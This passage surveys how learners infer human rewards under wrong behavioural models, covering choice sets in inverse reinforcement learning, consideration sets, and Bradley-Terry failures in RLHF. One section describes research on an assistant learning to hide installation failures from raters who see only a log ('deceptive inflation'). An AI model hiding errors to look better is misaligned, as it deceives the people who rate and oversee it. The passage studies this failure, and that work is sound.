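Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. The agent started in one corner and had 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Some squares contained lava. The learner knew what the goal was worth and had to infer the weights on lava and on each step taken. For every class and gridworld, they drew six random pairs of choice sets from the paths that were optimal under at least one candidate reward, for 24 runs per class. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set.

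The learner inferred the reward twice, once assuming the person's real set of options and once assuming the wrong one. Regret here is the true reward lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first, so it can be negative.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.06 | 6.38 |

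The median regret was 0 in every class, because the wrong set usually changed the learner's belief too little to change its route. The harm in B3 came from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half of the class's total.

The researchers also compared the entropy of the two inferred beliefs, which measures how uncertain the learner is. The average change was 0.256 in A1 and −0.256 in A2, which they interpreted as overconfidence in A1 and underconfidence in A2. A3 tended to resemble A1, and B2 tended to resemble A2, while B3 showed no clear pattern.

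Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are not a realistic model of what people overlook, so they added one run with a plausible human bias. In a fifth gridworld, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, since in ordinary speech a goal is where you stop. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere. The person had not thought of that path and showed a long one through lava. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2, the class this error belongs to.

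### Why errors in A1 and A2 cancel

The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because of a theorem. Suppose the person would make the same choice c from either of two sets, X and Y, and let G(X, c) be the true reward the learner earns after seeing c and assuming the set X. If the person's set is X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is G(X, c) − G(Y, c). Swapping the sets reverses the sign, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. The same argument applies to the entropy change, and to A3, because swapping the sets in an A3 error gives another A3 error.

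The theorem applies only if the person would choose the same option from both sets, which excludes the B classes, where the person would have chosen the missing option. It also requires errors in the two directions to be equally common. Learners usually assume that people can choose anything physically possible, but people overlook options, so A2 errors should be far more common than A1 errors and are not guaranteed to cancel. Even when the average error is zero, errors in single cases can be large, as the standard deviations show.

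### How the learner infers the opposite of the truth

The worst inference occurs when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. This cannot happen in the A classes, because the person's choice is the best option in both sets. In B2, the learner's set contains everything the person could have chosen, so if the person had at least two options, it also contains something worse that they rejected. In B3, the learner's set may contain nothing worse than what the person chose.

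In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person has only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. A learner that assumes the options were shorter paths with less lava infers that the person likes both lava and long walks, when they dislike both. If the learner's set also includes the person's other path, as in B2, the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but still infers that they like the extra steps. The peanut shopper is the exception in B2 because, if she would have preferred the dull pack, her single option is also the worst one in the learner's set.

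### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, because that makes A2 more likely and B3 less. The evidence that A2 errors help is very weak, because a mean of −0.04 over 24 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49, is indistinguishable from zero. Their run with the human bias, in which the learner's set was too large, is also evidence against this advice.

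Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who always picks the best available option. If the learner's set leaves out some of the person's real options but adds no others, the person's choice is still the best in it, so the true reward always fits. At worst, the set contains only the choice itself, so every reward fits and the learner learns nothing. If the set includes options the person did not have, one of them may be better than the person's choice. The true reward then no longer fits, and the learner can become certain of a false one. In their example, a person steering a robot arm by joystick cannot help spilling three quarters of the coffee. A learner that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright infers that the person wanted to spill it.

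The learner can get out of B3 either by adding the options it missed or by removing the ones the person didn't have. In the canteen example, adding the sandwich raises the learner's belief in the diner's true values from 27 to 69 per cent, while removing the curry raises it only to 50. In the peanut shop, removing the dull pack gives the correct answer, and no addition would. A small set is safer in the worst case, but the learner loses evidence if the person did consider and reject the options left out.

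The two papers also disagree about the learner's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too large a set of options makes the learner overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues report underconfidence for A2. The proof covers only people who choose perfectly, and with a noisy model the learner can become either overconfident or underconfident. But Freedman and colleagues attribute negative regret to greater confidence in the true reward, and A2 had the negative mean regret in their results. The two papers would agree if Freedman and colleagues' entropy figures had the wrong sign.

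A learner cannot find the right set of options just by waiting for people to demonstrate them. If a person with β = 5 for keeping a cup upright can either tilt it or flip it over, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they will flip it at all in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives from the demonstration itself, by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. In their test, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-jointed arm through three tasks that the researchers had made too hard to demonstrate properly. The new method recovered the intended reward more accurately, and with less regret, than a learner that assumed the students could do anything.

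None of the students in that study failed on purpose. Someone who tilts the cup slightly on purpose may also tilt it less than in the clumsier alternatives, and the learner could wrongly infer that they want it upright.

### Consideration sets

Economists call the options a person actually weighs the "consideration set", and they have long known that inference from choices can fail when the observer doesn't know this set. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) points out that any choice could come from a person who noticed only the option they chose, so an observer can infer nothing about preferences without some assumption that restricts attention.

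Even a weak assumption about which options people consider can help recover their preferences. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) found that the standard model of limited attention revealed no preferences for 63 per cent of the subjects in an experiment. When they assumed that everybody compared at least two options, they recovered some preferences for every subject, about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention. The model fitted the subjects' behaviour almost as well with the extra assumption.

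In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) similarly assume that a person considers at least κ (kappa) of n options. If the person picks the best of those considered, the choice must be among the n − κ + 1 best overall. For example, if a diner considered at least two of three dishes and chose the soup, we can infer only that soup is not her least favourite.

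They applied this to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Earlier estimates had implied implausibly high risk aversion, and economists had proposed new theories of how people weigh risks. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household considered at least three deductibles. Low risk aversion then explained the data, with at least a quarter of households practically indifferent to risk, but more than three in four households must have ignored at least one deductible. This looks like the peanut error on real data, since a household that never considered the high deductibles seems more risk-averse than it is. The conclusion depends on households judging their risk of an accident correctly, because overestimating it would also lead them to buy too much cover.

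Another approach builds the set of options from the person's own past choices. For the peanut shopper, this set contains only the flashy pack, so the learner correctly infers nothing. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, corrected an earlier claim that any part of the true consideration set is safe to use under the Boltzmann formula. In general, the learner has to correct for how the smaller set was formed. The learner can skip this correction only if every option in the smaller set would have been equally likely to lead to that set if the person had chosen it.

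*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) proves that sets built from past choices give the right estimates as the numbers of people and of past choices grow, provided that tastes and options stay the same. This is expected, because a Boltzmann-rational person eventually picks everything they consider. Guevara's simulations suggest that five past choices may be enough, but sometimes more are needed. Suppose every diner considers only curry and soup, values curry 1 more, and has β = 1. From six lunches each, the learner infers a gap of 0.77, however many diners it observes. Diners who took curry every time have a set of one dish, so their choices give the learner no information about the gap, and the remaining diners took soup more often than average. With 21 lunches each, the estimate is 1.00.

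Which options people notice can also depend on what they like, and Freedman and colleagues' random sets leave this out. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) found that shoppers with different choice sets also had different tastes in brands. In one market, one brand's estimated share if everybody considered every brand rose from 17 to 50 per cent when the model allowed for unobserved sets.

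*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes how the options a person considers could depend on her preferences. Suppose two diners both like curry best, but each thinks of new dishes only by association with the best dish she has thought of so far. Both start with the sandwich, which reminds them of soup. The diner who prefers soup to the sandwich then thinks of curry, because soup reminds her of it. The diner who prefers the sandwich stays with it and never thinks of curry. A learner that assumes both diners considered every dish wrongly infers that the second likes sandwiches better than curry.

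### Constraints the learner cannot see

Sometimes people know about an option but cannot take it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies experts whose controls limit them, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along only some axes at a time. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that reflects the limits of the joystick. Li and colleagues instead reward the robot for progress towards the state in which the demonstration ended, whatever actions it uses, and extend this reward to states the expert never visited. On a real arm, their method finished a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for imitation.

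This supports Jonnavittula and Losey's view that a learner should not assume people could have done everything the robot can. The method works because Li and colleagues already assume a good deal about the reward, namely that the person wants to reach the final state soon. If the expert had taken a longer route to avoid a laptop, a robot trained this way might take the shorter path over it.

Other researchers infer the constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as using experts' demonstrations to infer the unstated constraints they obey. According to *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), the first method of this kind assumed that any path with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must be forbidden, because the expert would otherwise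 have taken it. It then added as few constraints as needed to explain the demonstrations.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods for inferring constraints have to know the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that there are no constraints. If the learner knows that the shopper prefers cheap peanuts, it can infer that the dull pack was somehow unavailable to her. If it knows that she saw both packs, it can infer that she likes flashy packaging. It can't infer either from the purchase alone.

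Asking her would settle the matter in the shop, but asking for another demonstration doesn't always work. Merker and colleagues, whose robot requests new demonstrations of neglected features, list physical difficulty as one reason people neglect them, so a person who can't hold the cup upright still won't be able to when the robot asks.

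## Reading preference comparisons through the wrong choice model

A person who can't keep the cup upright while steering it can still see whether it is upright. A person who compares recorded paths, called a rater, can therefore say which of two is better even if one is beyond their own skill. The learner can infer a reward from many such comparisons without observing anyone act.

The usual behavioural model for these answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that the rater prefers option a to option b as

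P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. If a rater prefers curry to soup 73 per cent of the time, the formula gives curry a reward 1 higher than soup.

Reward models for language models use this formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a network that scores responses so that the raters' picks are as probable as possible under the formula. They then tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the scoring network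 but uses the same formula.

Comparisons remove several errors that affect demonstrations. The learner knows the choice set, because it showed the rater both options. A rater who compares finished walks does not have to plan, so a false fear of floods no longer matters. A rater can also compare arriving at an open stall with arriving at a closed one, which reveals the gap that demonstrations left undetermined. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the answers follow the formula, comparisons between all possible trajectories determine the total reward of each one, up to a shared constant.

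Impatience does as much harm as before if the walker judges the two roads on paper as he would at the fork.

### What the fit preserves when the formula is wrong

With unlimited data and a correct formula, the fitted rewards reproduce the result of every pairing. With a wrong formula they usually cannot, but the total wins predicted for each option still equal its actual total. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this property to prove that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking is therefore still correct under a wrong formula if options with higher true reward also win more comparisons overall.

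A wrong noise curve usually passes this test. Suppose a diner values curry, soup and sandwich at 3, 2 and 0, but her judgement of each dish is off by an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. She prefers curry to soup 76 per cent of the time, soup to sandwich 92 per cent and curry to sandwich 98 per cent. If we rescale the fitted rewards so that curry is worth 3 and sandwich 0, soup gets 2.05 instead of 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank the options correctly whenever the errors for different options are independent and follow the same distribution, under a mild condition on its shape.

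A rater who picks the better dish 80 per cent of the time, however large the gap, leaves the learner worse off. The fitted rewards still rank the dishes correctly, but they put the soup halfway between the other two, at 1.5 instead of its true value of 2. A planner using them would be indifferent between the soup and a coin toss between curry and sandwich, although the toss is worth only 1.5. A learner can also avoid assuming a choice curve: *Sign-SZPO* (2025) offers a method with provable guarantees for when the function linking rewards to choices is unknown.

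### Options that split the vote

Developers sometimes ask raters to pick from a list of more than two options and apply the Boltzmann formula to the whole list. The formula implies that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on the list, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing somebody's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. If we add "feline" to the list, the formula with three equal rewards predicts a third of the votes for each word. But the dog lovers still choose "dog", and the cat lovers split their votes between two words for the same animal.

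Vote splitting can make the learner value the minority's preferred kind of response above the majority's. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 per cent prefer another, and every list holds two responses of the first kind and one of the second. If the majority's votes split evenly, the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the votes, so the learner infers that the minority's kind is worth ln(4/3), or 0.29, more. From pairs with one response of each kind, it would have inferred that the majority's kind is worth 0.41 more.

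Xu and colleagues derive the support that the first kind needs to come out ahead, which depends on the length of the list and on how common that kind is among the listed responses. If 80 per cent of the responses are of the first kind, their formula requires support from 50 per cent of people with pairs, as it should, but 60 per cent with lists of three, 66 per cent with lists of four and 78 per cent with lists of ten. The majority's preferred kind is thus at a disadvantage when the language model that generates the lists produces it often.

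Their experiment used responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They simulated the raters with GPT-4, asking it for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. Each training question offered either one response from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and in both formats the raters picked a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model fitted to the first format chose the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. The one fitted to the second did so in fewer than 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The test covers one prompt and no human raters, but the result is expected, because splitting 70 per cent among three GPT-4 responses gives each about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent for the single GPT-3.5 response.

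Pairs prevent this kind of splitting only when the learner fits a reward and then maximises it. Some methods instead treat the language model's probabilities as the reward. Xu and colleagues show that if 60 per cent of people prefer one idea to another, but the preferred idea can be phrased in 10 ways and the other in 100, such a method expresses the preferred idea only 13 per cent of the time. They expect these methods to favour longer messages, because those have more paraphrases.

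Even when raters compare pairs and a reward is fitted to their choices, the result can depend on which other options they compare. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favourite, B, over R when these were the only two options. Adding a third option, G, to the comparisons led the tuned policy to put almost all its probability on R. The fitted reward depends on each option's total wins, which change when another option is added.

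### Raters who want different things

Suppose 55 per cent of raters value option A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the option they like more, A wins 55 per cent of comparisons, and the learner infers that A is worth ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, more than B. But A's average value is 0.55 and B's is 0.945, because the second group prefers B by 1 and the first group prefers A by only 0.1.

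More data cannot correct this, because raters with different values could produce the same votes. If 55 per cent of raters valued A at 1 and B at 0, and 45 per cent valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, A would again win 55 per cent of the votes, but this time it would also have the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only such anonymous choices can always rank options by their average value.

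As with demonstrations, noise helps here because the learner can infer how large the stakes are from errors that depend on them. If both groups follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 10, the first group, which hardly cares, votes for A only 73 per cent of the time, while the second almost always votes for B. A then wins 40 per cent of comparisons, and the learner correctly ranks B first. A wins most comparisons only if β is above about 23.

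Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but that the learner does not see, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so their votes train the chatbot to leave the grants out. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority.

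The Borda count explains why strong preferences get too little weight. An option's Borda count equals its average percentile in each rater's own ranking, so the size of a gap matters only if other options fall within it. In one of their constructions, 60 per cent of raters value a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90 per cent value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Majority votes between pairs give the same order, because a beats both others by 60 to 40 and b beats c by 90 to 10. But b wins 65 per cent of its comparisons and a wins only 60 per cent, so the fit ranks b first. Voting rules of this kind also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

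### How much average value pooled comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value of the policy a method produces. In their model, every user has values between 0 and 1 and compares options by the Boltzmann formula with the same β. Even with unlimited users, each answering once, no method can guarantee a ratio below

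(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. For the Bradley-Terry fit they prove that the ratio is at most the square of this number. Turned into shares of the best achievable average, the two results give these guarantees.

| β | The most any method can guarantee | What the Bradley-Terry fit guarantees at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

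These are worst cases over all populations, so typical losses may be far smaller. In the table, the problem again grows as raters become more decisive.

The fit does worse when the tuned model must stay close to the original one. In an example based on their proof, β = 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but two users in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. On average a is worth 0.1 and b only 0.0002. Yet against c, a wins 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and b wins 2.5, because the few users who like b always vote for it. If raters hardly ever compare a with b directly, the fit ranks b above a. This does no harm if the tuned model can produce c, but if the original model almost never produces c, the tuned model has to produce a or b, and it produces b.

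Gölz and colleagues prove that in this setting the loss can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for the policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its guarantee always equals the best possible one in the table. In the *Jackpot!* simulation, a method built on the same idea kept choosing B whether or not raters also compared G.

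Other work examines what additional information would help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that every reward consistent with the data leads to the same best policy if and only if people's rewards are combined as a weighted average. But anonymous comparisons may fail to reveal this average. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a proof that pairwise answers cannot identify the mixture of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. These rankings carry the missing information, but applying the usual formula to them leads to vote splitting.

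### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. The network outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, either as a bell curve or as probabilities for ten fixed values. A wide distribution signals that people disagree about the response, or that they judged it by standards that give different scores.

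They tested this on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A network could infer the standard from the prompt, so they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

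| Training labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 4% | 50% |
| Both, one score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, distribution, average | 32% | 66% |
| Both, distribution, 1st percentile | 13% | 66% |

Scoring each response by the bottom of its distribution halved the number of harmful choices with almost no loss of helpfulness. The distributions could also be used to detect that the labels mixed two standards. The bell-curve model attributed 53 per cent of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when the labels followed both standards, compared with 77 and 89 per cent when they followed only one or the other.

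Ranking responses by the 1st percentile favours those that are not rated badly under any standard, which is what a designer wants for harmful requests, but it does not estimate the average. The impossibility proof still applies to the method. When A and B are the only options, a distribution that explains the 55 per cent cannot show which option people disagree about.

### Raters who look harder at some pairs

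A rater may also be less reliable on some pairs than on others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the options are nearly equal from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a fluent answer with a subtle mistake. Both produce votes close to 50–50, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as small gaps. Xing's model for the log odds of a pair is

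log odds = η + β × gap,

where β measures the attention that the rater gives to this pair and η is a habit unrelated to the reward, such as picking the first option or the more familiar format.

If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fit only rescales the reward. If β varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C but barely notice the other differences, so A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A beats C 60 per cent and B beats C 88 per cent. The majority is right on every pair, but the fit puts B first because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A only 60. This is the same error as in the population with three options, but here a single rater with one set of values is enough to cause it. Demonstrators who chose more carefully at dinner than at lunch distorted the reward in a similar way.

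*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives another example, with four responses, in which the fitted reward doesn't match the votes. One pair of responses loses three of its four match-ups with the other pair and wins the fourth 98 per cent of the time. The log odds favour the first pair on average, but the fitted reward gives the second pair the higher mean. This is because a lopsided match-up raises the average log odds a lot but adds at most one win per comparison to the win totals, which determine the fit.

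A learner needs many more votes when attention is low. If the learner knows β and the gap between two options is 1, Xing's bound implies that the learner needs at least 4 votes at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1 to pick the better option with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. If the learner doesn't know β or η, no number of votes is enough, because every reward fits the data perfectly under some combination of attention and habit.

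To test whether any reward fits, one can check that the log odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log odds of A over C, and that the same holds around every longer loop. Xing ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no score can represent made up 4.2 per cent of the total, measured by squared size. Chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average and exceed 3.5 per cent one time in twenty.

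So a single score per model does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence fell below the usual threshold. Differences among prompts and voters could also cause the misfit without any difference in attention. The test also misses some errors. If voters habitually prefer familiar formats, a single score per model still fits perfectly, and that preference becomes part of the reward.

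A second data set suggests that a learner could also record response times. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. Individuals' sensitivity to the gap varied sixfold. An observer could infer almost nothing about the size of the gap from a single answer, but could infer more from the response time, since people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps. This may not carry over to options with hidden flaws, which the bars did not have, because a rater who overlooks a subtle mistake might answer quickly.

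### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even attentive raters can be wrong about what they cannot see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of a trajectory, form a belief about the rest and then answer by the Boltzmann formula as if that belief were right. When each trajectory always produces the same observations, a learner that assumes the raters saw everything converges to a reward that scores each trajectory by how good it looks to them.

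One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. To add numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, a failure with a hidden message −5 and no attempt 0. The installation succeeds half the time, so trying openly is worth 1 and trying while hiding errors is worth 0.5. When the log is empty, the rater thinks it 90 per cent likely that the assistant did not try and 10 per cent likely that it hid a failure, and so values an empty log at −0.5. The learner therefore values hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, which is more than the 1 for trying openly, and the planner hides them. The planner would still hide errors if the rater, seeing an empty log, put the chance of a hidden failure anywhere below 80 per cent.

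Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. Suppose another package always installs successfully, and the assistant can either stay silent, which has a value of 6, or print a long report that annoys the user, which has a value of 5. If the rater thinks that silence means success only 10 per cent of the time, a silent success looks worth 0.6, so the planner prints the report.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, because it increases the rater's overestimate of what the policy achieves. The second, overjustification, gives up reward to reduce the rater's underestimate. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not optimal, and an optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these behaviours relative to the optimal one.

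A rater's ignorance is more dangerous than a demonstrator's in one respect, because it gives the planner a reason to seek out whatever the rater cannot see. When a demonstrator walks the near road because he has never noticed the far one, the learner only copies his mistake.

Modelling the rater's beliefs only partly helps. In the first example, a success produces the same log whether or not errors are hidden. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely after seeing a success, adding 10 to the reward for one and subtracting 10 from the other doesn't change any of the rater's answers. This is S′-redistribution over the rater's beliefs instead of the outcomes of an action, and it can again make hiding errors look like the best policy. In four simulated settings, the standard learner always learned a suboptimal policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the optimal policy in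 three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck.

They prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred total reward. The constant of proportionality depends on how sharply the rater's observations distinguish trajectories. They also point out that people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, so a practical method would need to model people's expectations about the few features that matter.

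The learner may also see only part of the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that must estimate the hidden state with an imperfect model of the dynamics before it can interpret the answers. The bound on the learner's reward error includes one term for ordinary sampling error and another for error in the state estimates.

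### Bounded errors and methods that assume less

Hong and colleagues' bound for demonstrations depended on strong log-concavity, which often fails in that setting. For comparisons, strong log-concavity holds automatically if the gaps between options have a known limit. The curvature c is then the smallest value of p(1 − p) within that limit, where p is the probability that the first option is chosen.

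We can check this on the 55 and 45 per cent groups. The average gap between A and B is −0.395, for which the formula predicts that A wins 40 per cent of comparisons. A actually wins 55 per cent, which gives a KL divergence of 0.044. With gaps between −1 and 1, c is 0.197, so the error in the gap can be at most 0.67, and the actual error is 0.60. The bound holds, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking, because the error is larger than the gap.

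*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for the whole fitted ranking that hold even when no Bradley-Terry reward matches the preferences, with extra terms that measure the misfit. It also notes that no single score can represent circular preferences, and that the methods which handle them do without a reward. This matters to a learner that needs the reward for something other than choosing among the options that raters compared. Nash learning can pick a response that wins votes, but it gives a planner no way to work out how much the walker would give up to reach the far prize.

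Another line of work guards against a wrong model by adding a second one. In statistics, a doubly robust estimate combines two models and stays valid if either is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) combines a model of the raters' preferences with a model of the reference policy, which generated the responses. Its simulations test the method with either or both models wrong, and they make the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. On a data set of text summaries, the method won 72.5 per cent of comparisons against DPO while using Bradley-Terry as its preference model. However, the known error in that data set is in the reference policy, so the result is weak evidence of how much the method gains when the choice model is wrong.

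## Learning the human's biases instead of assuming them

A walker who takes the near road may not care much about the far prize, may discount future rewards steeply, may fear floods, or may not have noticed the turning. In the cases so far, the learner assumed one such explanation, and when that assumption was wrong, it often inferred the wrong reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could instead infer from behaviour both what people want and how they choose actions to get it.

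Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A learner that allows only for random mistakes cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and had hoped to finish early, or overestimated it and had hoped to finish even later. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues would not want an AI system to act on that inference by deleting her draft so that she can write it again.

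### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward and biases. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner is part of the person and contains all their rationality, biases and false beliefs. (The algorithm that later acts on the inferred reward is called the assistant here.) The learner sees the policy p(R) and has to split it into p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the true dynamics and the person's policy in every state, to make the task as easy as they can.

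Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. If a walker always takes the far road, at least five pairs of planner and reward would produce exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What the assistant does with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | Near prize 1, far prize 3 | Takes the far road |
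| Minimises the discounted total | Near prize −1, far prize −3 | Takes the near road |
| Ignores the reward and goes far | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step the walker takes, 0 for any other | Copies the walker |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step the walker takes, 0 for any other | Takes the near road |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Watching the walker in a hundred other towns does not rule them out, because his behaviour across all the towns is a longer policy that the learner can split in the same five ways. A second environment helped with the stall and its opening hours only because the learner already knew how the walker planned.

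A learner that cannot exclude any reward can do great harm. For any reward, the assistant loses the difference in value between the best policy and its own, and if the negative of that reward is the true one, it loses the difference between its own policy and the worst. These two losses add up to the full range between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half the range or more. At the fork, the range is 2.44 − 1 = 1.44. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 0.72 on average under either reward, and one that picks a road loses 1.44 if it picks wrongly.

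### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue in four steps that choosing the simplest explanation does not help.

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the policy by applying one to the other. The policy therefore needs at most a few more instructions than the simplest pair that fits it.
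2. A program that contains the policy can produce any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions, such as "follow this policy and set every reward to 0".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Two minus signs, one in the planner and one before the reward, turn any pair into its opposite. The true reward and its negative therefore have almost the same complexity.

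These steps are sound in any programming language that can express the operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the walker's true planner and reward a one-letter name, but they would already have to know that planner and reward.

Even a slightly longer pair can be much less probable, however. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest by that margin, Occam's razor would select it. But margins this small can depend on the language used to describe the pairs. Many software libraries for optimisation offer only a routine that minimises, and with such a routine the walker who minimises prizes of −1 and −3 takes less code to describe than the one who maximises prizes of 1 and 3.

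Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any split people would find reasonable is much longer to describe than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A reasonable split has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The split also depends on who makes it. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other choice.

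This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. A full account of somebody's wants and biases is surely long, but so is the shortest program for their behaviour. If the brain really produces behaviour through something like wants and biases, that program may already contain them. The conjecture matters less than it seems to, though, because the tie between a reward and its negative does not depend on it.

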